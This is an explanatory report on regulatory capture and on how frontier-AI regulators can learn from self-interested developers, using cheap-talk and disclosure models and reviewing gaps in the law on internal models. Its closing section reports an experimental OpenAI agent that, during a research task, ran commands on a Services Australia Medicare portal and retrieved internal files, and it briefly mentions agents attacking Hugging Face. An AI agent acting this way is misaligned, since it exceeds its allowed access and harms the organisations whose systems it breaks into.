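# Regulatory capture and the use of industry information in overseeing frontier AI

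## What is regulatory capture, and what do only AI developers know?

Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence need facts about it, and the companies that build it hold most of those facts. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), knows more than anyone else about what its newest model can do and what it would cost to make that model safer. It also has the most to gain or lose from what governments decide. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance come to depend on dominant technology firms for expertise, though these firms "are not disinterested".

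*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture by two conditions: a policy outcome is against the public interest, and it results from industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that serves the public is therefore not capture, even if a company lobbied hard for it. Nor is a bad law that a legislature wrote without any company's help, even if the law enriches an industry.

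Suppose a developer's engineers tell an agency that a safety test it plans to require gives meaningless scores, and the agency drops the test. The public gains if the engineers are right. But if they are wrong and nobody at the agency knows enough to notice, the result is capture, even though the lobbying records would look the same in both cases.

Shutting companies out would therefore be a poor remedy. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view into the firms, and AI regulators are short of both. But companies' useful information comes mixed with self-interested advocacy. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime, and who combined helpful information with points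 that suited the company. The underlying problem is information asymmetry, which means that the developer knows things relevant to a decision that the regulator does not. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee, and that capture can grow out of ordinary contact between the two sides, without corruption.

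Proving capture in a particular case is harder than defining it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives an example from American banking. In 1992 a California resident, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but Kwak points out that one can argue in good faith that exempting banks from fifty sets of state fee limits makes credit cheaper, and that the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. It is therefore open to dispute both whether the rule harmed the public and whether the industry was responsible for it. Harm to the public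 is especially hard to establish in AI policy, since people do not agree on what AI regulation is for.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which industry must turn regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and do so by its own intent and action. They think anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They accept that this test will miss some real cases, and prefer that to false allegations because they think observers allege capture far too readily.

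A definition of capture for AI should still require evidence, but requiring intent excludes too many cases. Much of what follows concerns self-serving advice, meaning information or recommendations shaped, knowingly or not, by what the adviser gains from the decision. If a developer misjudges its own risks and sincerely passes the error on to regulators, it has no intent to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss would therefore not call the resulting bad rule capture, even though the public is no better protected than if the developer had intended harm. The wider definition that Wei and colleagues use covers this case.

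Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency, and weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. In the conclusion to the same volume, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak. If they are right, a finding of capture is usually a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it.

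### From protected incumbents to weak rules

People worried about regulatory capture before there was a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly favor the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the first American regulators were captured. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

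Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein described industry-friendly agencies in the 1950s, but economists had no explanation for them until George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* offered one in 1971. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries demand. He claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. It may want subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. An industry with political power will usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the cash. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938.

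Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his claim. He found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where longer average railroad hauls meant that trucks threatened the railroads less. He attributed this to the influence of farm and railroad interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that thinly populated states would also have long rail hauls, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature acting only in the public interest might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that events soon ran counter to his theory. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and had imposed environmental rules that industry opposed.

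Most commentators on AI who speak of capture still have Stigler's picture in mind, in which large firms welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. A licence that only three companies could obtain would be the obvious case. Later scholars widened the idea to cover rules that are too weak, and Wei and colleagues follow them. Their examples of captured outcomes include missing or weak regulation, product standards written to suit particular firms, unenforced laws, exemptions for favoured companies, and agencies without the money to do their work. A case from finance before the crisis of 2007–2009 bears directly on AI. Kwak recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which gave them room to borrow more. In return, the commission received new powers of oversight, which it hardly used.

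Capture can mean rules that are too strict or too lax, so opposite camps can both call the same bill a case of capture. People disagree about which kind of rules frontier developers actually seek.

Where a regulator knows little, information capture and cultural capture matter more than the familiar means of bribes, donations and job offers. In information capture, an industry shapes what policymakers know by withholding, selecting or framing information, or by supplying too much of it. The term originally had a narrower meaning. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used it for flooding agencies with more material than they can process, which American law encourages by doing so little to make participants filter what they submit. Cultural capture needs no bargain, because in Kwak's account regulators come to favour the views of people they identify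 with, meet socially or look up to, and may believe throughout that they are serving the public.

### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

Several public bodies need developers' information. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models, largely by agreement with their developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also evaluates models by agreement and works on measurement and standards. American states have their own authorities. In California, for example, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them.

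How far these bodies depend on the companies varies a good deal with the kind of fact.

Training runs are the part of AI development most visible from outside, at least in their size. Ball notes that governments can track computing hardware much more easily than software because it is a physical good. An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a data centre holds and how much power it draws can estimate the scale of what a company trains there, but cannot learn which data went in, what methods the company used or what went wrong. Regulators need both kinds of fact to decide which models a law covers. Several laws and bills, including the EU's AI Act, use the amount of computation in training as a trigger. Ball argues that many such thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the initial run. A regulator would have had to know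 how the companies' methods were changing to foresee this. Companies also sometimes disclose less over time. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when the industry norm was still to release certain data.

Test results are also partly public. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and many researchers do. But they cannot see the tests that the company ran and left out of its published report, the model's scores before the company added safeguards, or the number of attempts behind a reported figure. A regulator judging whether a model is safe enough to release, or which safeguards it needs, wants this information. Outside tests also become outdated quickly. Ball says developers change their models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour)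 almost weekly, often without an announcement.

Without the company's help, outsiders can learn about an unreleased model only through leaks, former employees and guesswork, and they may not know it exists. Yet officials must decide whether to require testing before release, or whether to warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of cyberattack, before the public can examine the model. Similarly, only the developer knows which of its models write its code or run its experiments, what permissions they have and who checks their work, unless it publishes that information. Regulators need it to decide whether safety and security duties should begin before a model goes on sale, a stage at which existing law has gaps. One attraction of Ball's proposal to regulate the firm rather than the model is that oversight of a firm can cover systems it builds only for itself.

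Whether outsiders learn of an incident depends partly on whether it harms them. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may notice and disclose the attack, though it may never learn that a model was involved. A near miss, such as an attack that the developer's own monitoring stopped, leaves no evidence outside the company. Near misses help a regulator decide whether existing safeguards work or where to send investigators, because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed. Developers of open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, often don't know about incidents either, because they usually cannot monitor use elsewhere.

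Some of what only the company knows is routine, such as the planned date of a release, the version and the customers who will get it first. Outsiders hear only rumours. A government laboratory needs the timetable to have staff and equipment ready, and a regulator needs it to judge how soon a rule must be in force.

Developers also have information about the burden of safeguards, including the money and computing time they require, the launches they delay, and the customers who leave because a cautious model refuses too many harmless requests. University researchers can measure some of this on open models, but not at the scale of a commercial service, because that depends on the company's traffic and accounts. Every decision about how strict a rule should be rests on such figures, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer high estimates, since these support weaker rules.

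Developers' own knowledge is also limited. As Ball says, researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them, and he doubts that anyone will ever solve the problem perfectly. A company can state how many chips it used, but it can offer only test results and a judgement on whether its next model could help a novice build a weapon. The regulator cannot repeat most of the tests, so it has to decide how much to trust that judgement.

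## How much can a regulator learn from an adviser with a stake in the decision?

A regulator that cannot repeat a developer's tests has to ask what the developer would gain by misreporting them. Economists have worked on this problem since around 1980, and their results depend heavily on whether the listener can check what the adviser reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two approaches. One assumes that advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the listener can verify whatever they report. The other deals with "cheap talk", statements that advisers can make freely and nobody can check. A developer's opinion that its next model could not help a novice build a weapon is close to cheap talk, while the logs of a particular test are closer to a verifiable fact.

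### Why only rough reports are credible

Sobel and Crawford (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The adviser in that version wants a higher number than the listener does, but the mathematics is the same for an adviser who wants a lower one, as a developer facing a safety rule probably would.

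Suppose a new AI model poses a risk somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the value and the regulator does not. The developer sends the regulator a message, which the regulator cannot check. The regulator then chooses how strict a rule to impose, on the same scale, and wants strictness to equal the risk. The developer wants it lower by a fixed amount b, the preference gap. If the risk is 0.6 and b is 0.05, the regulator would want a strictness of 0.6 and the developer 0.55. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wanted. Each side knows the other's preferences.

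The developer in this model wants stricter rules when the risk is higher, as a company might if it feared being blamed for a disaster. Its advice is useful only because its interests partly match the regulator's. Wolitzky points out that an adviser who wants the same extreme decision whatever the facts cannot convey any information by talking.

Suppose the regulator believed any number it heard. At a risk of 0.6, the developer would report 0.55 and get the rule it wanted. A regulator that knew b would add 0.05 to every report to correct for this, and the developer would then report 0.50 to get the same rule. Whatever correction the regulator applies, the developer gains by lowering its report a little further, so exact reports are never credible.

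Rough reports can be credible because they prevent the developer from understating the risk by a small amount. For example, the developer might be able to report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, to which the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. If the risk is 0.6, the developer would prefer a strictness of 0.55. Reporting "medium" leads to 0.70, which is stricter than it wants. But reporting "low" would lead to 0.27, which is far too lax even for the developer, so it truthfully reports "medium".

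The boundaries between messages must fall where the developer is indifferent between the two neighbouring rules. After each message, the regulator's best rule is the middle of the range that the message covers. At a boundary, then, the developer's preferred rule, which lies b below the boundary, has to be halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. That happens only if the upper range is narrower than the lower one by exactly 4b. With N messages filling the whole scale, the lowest range has a width of 1/N + 2b(N−1) and the highest a width of 1/N − 2b(N−1). Since the highest range must have some width, the number of messages is limited:

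2N(N−1)b < 1

Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their general model has this form. An equilibrium is a pattern of reporting and rule-making in which neither side would gain by changing only its own part. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a sound proof of the same theorem.

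The regulator's loss follows from the widths. Within a range of width w its average squared error is w²/12, and the risk falls in that range with probability w. Adding up the ranges gives an expected loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3

The first term is the regulator's expected loss if the N ranges were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With no information, N is 1, the regulator sets strictness at 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

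At b = 0.05, the developer can use three messages, and the expected loss is about 0.016. This is about 81% lower than the regulator's expected loss without advice, even though both sides know the developer is biased. The improvement is smaller when measured by the typical (root-mean-square) error, which falls from 0.29 to 0.13, but it is still large. The benefit shrinks quickly as the gap widens. At b = 0.2, the developer can use only two messages, which remove 27% of the loss. At b = 0.25 and above, only one message is possible, so the advice conveys nothing.

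These figures are for the most informative equilibrium at each value of b. There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores whatever it hears and the developer, knowing this, doesn't try to say anything informative. A regulator that dismisses all industry advice on principle can therefore end up receiving advice with no useful information in it.

The developer also loses from its own lack of credibility. If it could commit to reporting the exact risk every time, the regulator would always match the rule to the risk, and the developer's expected loss would be b², or 0.0025 at b = 0.05. In the three-message equilibrium, that loss is about 0.018. A developer could therefore sincerely want a way to prove what it says, even though it would be tempted to distort its report in any single case.

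### Why a warning conveys more than reassurance

Each range is narrower than the one below it, so messages reporting higher risk are more precise. At b = 0.05, "low risk" covers 0 to 0.53, "medium" 0.53 to 0.87, and "high risk" 0.87 to 1. The regulator knows the risk four times as precisely after hearing "high" as after hearing "low". At b = 0.2, "low risk" covers 0 to 0.9, so a developer whose model has a risk of 0.85 sends the same message as one whose model is nearly harmless.

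The developer prefers light rules, so it has a motive to call a middling risk "low", and the regulator has to read "low" as covering both low and middling risks. The developer would not call a risk "high" without good reason. If a frontier developer announces that its own model has crossed a dangerous threshold, officials should usually take the statement close to face value. An announcement that a model is safe is much weaker evidence, because the developer might say the same about a model with middling risk.

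This asymmetry depends on the direction of the bias. Some firms might gain from strict rules that keep out rivals, as in Stigler's account. Others might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors. A warning from either kind of firm serves its own interests, so officials learn more when it admits that a product is mediocre or harmless. If officials do not know which way a developer is biased, they should discount both kinds of statement.

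### Ways to get more out of talk

The regulator can do a little better by communicating with the developer in several rounds. Wolitzky describes such a scheme, due to Krishna and Morgan, and works it out for b = 0.1. With a single message, the regulator can learn only whether the risk is above or below 0.7, and its expected loss is 0.0308. With several rounds, the developer first says whether the risk is above 0.8. If the developer says it is not, a random device that both sides trust lets the conversation continue with probability 5/9, and the developer then says whether the risk is above 0.6. Developers with very high risks admit it at the start, because otherwise the conversation might stop and leave them with a rule laxer than even they want.

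The expected loss falls only to 0.0300, which hardly seems worth the trouble. The benefit matters more in principle at larger gaps. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that long exchanges improve on a single message for gaps between 1/8 and about 0.35, including some at which one message would be worthless. However, an agency seems unlikely to run such a lottery with a company.

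How much the regulator learns depends more on the kind of question it asks. If the risk can take only a few widely spaced values, say 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a developer with a small bias (b = 0.05) will report it exactly, because even the smallest possible lie would bring a rule far laxer than it wants. Some facts come in this form, such as whether a model copied itself to an outside server. But when the underlying risk varies continuously, putting tick-boxes on a form does not have the same effect, because the developer can still understate the risk in cases near the boundaries.

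A regulator may also be able to learn from an adviser's comparison of two options. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller offers two goods to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Its honest ranking raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. A developer that must adopt one of two equally expensive safeguards could likewise be a good source on which works better, even if nobody should believe its view of how much protection the public needs. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight private preference for one option could determine the adviser's answer.

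### Should the regulator let the developer decide?

If so much information disappears between the developer and the regulator, it might be better to let the developer set the rule itself. Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, which he published in its final form in 2002, studied when someone in charge should hand over a decision rather than ask for advice. In the example above, a developer in control would use everything it knows and set strictness b below the risk every time, at a cost to the regulator of b². (This assumes that strictness can fall below zero when the risk is tiny. If it cannot, the cost is slightly lower.)

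At b = 0.05, the loss from delegation is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss under advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* summarises Dessein's influential conclusion that delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information. In the uniform case, this follows from the loss formula, because with two or more messages (N²−1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term alone is at least b². For small gaps, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, which shrinks much more slowly than b² as the two sides approach agreement.

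Delegation also beats deciding with no information as long as b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, a single message from the developer would be uninformative, but the regulator would do better to let the developer decide than to guess.

A regulator can improve on this by setting a minimum strictness. Wolitzky reports that the best arrangement of this kind lets the adviser choose freely within a limit. For a developer that prefers lax rules, the limit is a floor, and in the uniform case the best floor is a strictness of b. The regulator's expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3, which is lower than the loss from deciding without the adviser's information for any gap b below 0.5.

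| Preference gap b | Number of messages | Loss with advice | Loss if the developer decides | Loss if it decides above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

This is probably the best formal argument for leaving safety decisions to frontier developers, with or without a legal minimum, but it depends on assumptions that fit advanced AI badly.

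In the model the regulator knows the gap b, but in practice it doesn't. Because the loss from delegation rises with the square of the gap, this uncertainty raises the expected loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gap is 0.05 and a 20% chance that it is 0.4. The average gap is 0.12, and squaring that average gives a loss of about 0.014, but the expected loss is 0.034.

The gap may also be widest where harm is greatest. A developer's most dangerous model is likely to be its most capable, so delaying it would cost the developer the most revenue. Suppose a developer agrees with the regulator at every risk up to 0.9 but wants rules laxer by 0.5 above that. Its average gap is only 0.05. If the developer decides, the expected loss is 0.025, ten times the loss with a constant gap of 0.05, and all of it falls on the most dangerous tenth of cases.

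Squared losses also describe catastrophe poorly, because they give equal weight to a rule that is too strict and one that is too lax by the same amount. When the developer decides, the rule is always too lax. Suppose a rule that is too lax is ten times as bad as one that is equally far off but too strict. An uninformed regulator would then set strictness at about 0.76 to guard against laxity, and delegating to the developer would be better than deciding without information only if b were below about 0.14, half the earlier figure. For irreversible harms, the true ratio may be much higher than ten.

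Delegation also works only if the regulator can promise not to act on what it learns from the developer's free choice. A regulator that sees a strictness of 0.55 and knows b is 0.05 can infer a risk of 0.6, and it will then want to tighten the rule. A developer that expects this will choose a laxer rule to begin with, and the parties are back to cheap talk. No agency responsible for public safety should promise to hold back when it learns that a model is dangerous.

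Dessein's comparison also takes the expert's knowledge as given, whereas AI developers choose which tests to run. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert decides what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he learns which action is best for him and takes it. But if he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on that kind of information. Under some conditions, he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and the decision-maker does better by taking his advice than by delegating the decision to him. A developer that has to persuade a regulator before release may likewise run tests that it would have skipped if the decision were its own.

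Intermediaries can also reverse the result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior's filtering of the reports can make the junior more willing to tell the truth. Over some range of disagreement, the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it. This would fail if the two officials made a private deal.

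### When the regulator can check the facts

All of these limits arise because the regulator cannot verify what it hears. When it can, the theory predicts that it will learn much more. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied an interested party that can report or conceal pieces of data but cannot falsify them. His main example is a salesman who knows the quality of a product, and he also names a regulated firm facing its regulator.

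Milgrom's argument can be applied to a developer that holds a verified test result placing its model's risk between 0 and 1, and that always prefers a lighter rule. If the regulator treats a silent developer as average and regulates it as if its risk were 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 will publish it to get a lighter rule. The developers that stay silent then have an average risk of 0.75. Once the regulator assumes 0.75 for them, those with results between 0.5 and 0.75 publish as well. This unravelling continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the informed party discloses everything relevant, and he credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

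A regulator can learn what a developer knows by assuming the worst about anything the developer leaves out. Milgrom extends this suspicion to vague statements. If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. Unless a developer gives the score, officials could likewise read its statement that a model is "below the threshold" for dangerous capabilities as a sign that the model is only just below.

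Full disclosure requires the regulator to know that the developer has something to disclose. Milgrom says that in his model the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't to others. Ronald Dye took up that case in 1985. A regulator in that position can't tell from a developer's silence alone whether a test went badly or was never run.

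Suppose there is a 75% chance that a developer has run a test, and developers that have not run it cannot prove that they haven't. In equilibrium, developers with results publish those showing a risk below 2/3 and hide the worst third. Half of all developers stay silent, and the regulator treats each of them as having a risk of 2/3. A rule based on that estimate is too strict for the half of silent developers that never ran the test, whose average risk is only 1/2, and too lax for the rest, whose hidden results average 5/6. If the chance that a developer has run the test falls to 50%, those with results hide the worst 41%.

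Regulators of frontier AI often cannot tell whether a company is withholding a test result or never ran the test. Outsiders cannot see unpublished tests, and new kinds of test appear so often that a company can plausibly claim not to have run any particular one. Suspicion alone therefore cannot make companies disclose everything. A duty to run specified tests would help more than a general appeal for transparency, because a company would no longer have an innocent reason for reporting no result. Penalties backed by audits would make hiding a result riskier.

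An agency's limited attention is a further obstacle. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the N facts that the salesman holds, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. Similarly, if a developer has ten test results and the agency has staff to study three, the agency will see the best three. It can avoid being misled by inferring that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but only if it knows that there were ten. An agency overwhelmed with documents, as in Wagner's account of information capture, may not know how many results the developer has.

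### Rival informants

A regulator that cannot verify what its informants say can still check their reports against each other. In one scheme that Wolitzky discusses, two advisers both know the risk, and the regulator responds to any disagreement between them with a rule that both would hate. Each then tells the truth as long as it expects the other to. The scheme is fragile because advisers sometimes disagree by honest mistake. Battaglini, whose work Wolitzky summarises, allowed for a small chance that each adviser observes something random. He found that if the decision varies along a single scale, such as strictness, and the advisers' biases are large enough, no equilibrium is fully truthful.

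Battaglini's results are more encouraging for decisions with several dimensions. An adviser can be truthful about any dimension in which it has no stake, and two advisers with stakes in different things can together reveal everything. Two companies with biases along the same line are credible about the same matters, so the second cannot fill the gaps the first leaves. Even with different biases, full honesty can break down when the range of possible facts is bounded, and Wolitzky thinks it more realistic to expect several advisers to convey only part of what they know.

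Rivalry between informants is more useful when the regulator can check the facts they report. Milgrom and John Roberts examined competition among interested informants in 1986. As in a trial, a fact that hurts one side helps the other, which will therefore report it. The regulator does not have to draw clever inferences from silence, and it may not need to know what each party wants. But for every important fact, there must be at least one informant who knows it and would gain by reporting it.

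AI companies meet that condition for some facts. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's released model has a commercial reason to report it, but developers know much less about their competitors' unreleased models.

More informants may even leave the regulator worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when concealing or falsifying information is costly, one informant's openness can encourage the others to be open. When disclosing verifiable information is costly, one informant's openness can instead discourage the others, and a regulator with more informants can end up knowing less. For example, if each of five developers would have to spend months preparing evidence on the same hazard, each may leave the work to the other four.

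Rivalry between companies helps a regulator least when they all want the same thing. Suppose every frontier developer knows that a standard safety test misses a serious danger, and that admitting it would bring stricter rules for all of them. Even if they compete for customers, they have the same reason to keep quiet. A regulator that consults five of them will hear five reassuring accounts and may mistake them for independent confirmation. It would learn more from a single adviser with access to the same test results and no stake in lighter rules.

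## What does it cost a regulator to have no information from developers?

Without facts from developers, a regulator would have to treat very different models alike when deciding which to restrict. It may still be tempted to stop asking companies for information if five of them give it the same reassurance.

Suppose ten new models look the same from outside, and the regulator knows that one is dangerous but not which one. Restricting a harmless model deprives the public of 20 units of benefit, restricting the dangerous one loses nothing, and leaving the dangerous one unrestricted causes 100 units of harm. Restricting all ten would lose 180 units, so the regulator restricts none and the public suffers the 100 units of harm. If the harm were 300 units instead, the regulator would restrict all ten, nine of them needlessly. Information identifying the dangerous model would let the regulator avoid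 both mistakes by restricting only that model.

If there is a 50% chance that the developer of the dangerous model admits the danger, the expected loss halves in both cases, to 50 and 90. Engaging with self-interested companies can therefore be worthwhile, because without them the regulator has to guess. But the benefit depends on how the regulator interprets silence. If the danger would cause a loss of 1,000, a regulator that took silence as proof of safety would lose 500 on average, compared with 180 if it restricted every model without asking developers.

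Regulators use what they can see, which for AI is mostly the amount of computation used in training. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computation and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but argue that there may be no workable alternative until agencies can evaluate models well themselves. A computation threshold can catch a large, harmless model or miss a capable one, as in Ball's example of the first reasoning models. To set a better threshold, officials would need developers' findings on how factors such as computing time per answer and access to tools affect what a model can do.

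Officials who don't regularly receive information from developers may also have to resort to blunt emergency powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The public cannot tell whether the restrictions were unnecessary or the companies fixed something in the meantime.

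### Models that never reach the market

Regulators know least about models that a company uses only for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this use internal deployment. Employees often use versions without the refusals and filters that customers get, and they may let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Users complain about released models, researchers test them and competitors scrutinize them, but internal models get almost none of this attention. Regulators of other dangerous technologies begin oversight before a product goes on sale. Federal inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

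Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in regulating internal models. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Whether a law covers an internal model may depend on how much computation went into it, what it can do and how employees use it. Only the developer knows these things, and the regulator cannot demand this information until it has shown that the law applies.

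Kwon and Casper examine the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice (which explains how developers can comply), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. The problem is clearest in the federal bill. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from covered developers, but the department would first have to know which developers are covered. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore ignore its duties for an internal model for years, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

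The two state laws do better by requiring the largest developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York also requires these developers to register, which identifies them but not the internal models they run. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that should prompt a developer to review its risk assessments, or gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries.

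European law is less clear, and its boundaries remain untested. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models in operational use, because one of its explanatory recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system for its own use. But they also say developers must give regulators detailed reports with test results only for models placed on the market, so for internal models regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process. If the recital applies, the detailed reports might be required for those models too.

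The full circular problem therefore appears only in a bill, and even there it makes finding models harder than finding companies. Officials hardly need a register to know that OpenAI and Google train frontier models, but they may have no reason to ask about a particular internal model until something goes wrong.

Some of the law has changed since January. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that by December 2026 an Illinois law was due to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California was preparing to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An auditor inside a company could find a model that no official knew to ask about, provided the audit covers internal systems. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the federal government still relies on executive powers and laws written for other purposes.

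### The same problem in chemicals law

American chemicals law had a similar circular problem for forty years. For many chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed evidence of risk before it could demand the tests that would supply it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the agency could order manufacturers to test a chemical only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The agency also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary, and to issue a formal rule each time.

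In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. Since 1976 it had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Manufacturers had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it first, and only about 15% of their notices included health or safety test data. For the rest, the EPA relied largely on models that predicted a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. Like computation thresholds in AI, these predictions were a proxy for facts the regulator did not have.

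Lack of information does not fully explain the EPA's record on restricting chemicals. The agency spent ten years gathering evidence on asbestos before banning most uses in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome adequate restriction. The number of tests is therefore better evidence of the information problem than the number of restrictions, which also depends on how much the law required before the agency could act.

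Congress changed both parts of the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests when it needs information to review a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also decide on the risk of each new chemical before manufacture begins, and it no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option. Even with these powers, the EPA took until 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

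AI regulators start with less information than the EPA did in one respect. The EPA had an inventory of the chemicals on the market, but no regulator has a comparable list of the models that developers use internally.

### The Medicare portal

An internal model can also harm outsiders who don't know it exists. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme. The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the server and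 retrieved internal files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after finding it in a review of old training and evaluation runs. That review began after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on September 19.

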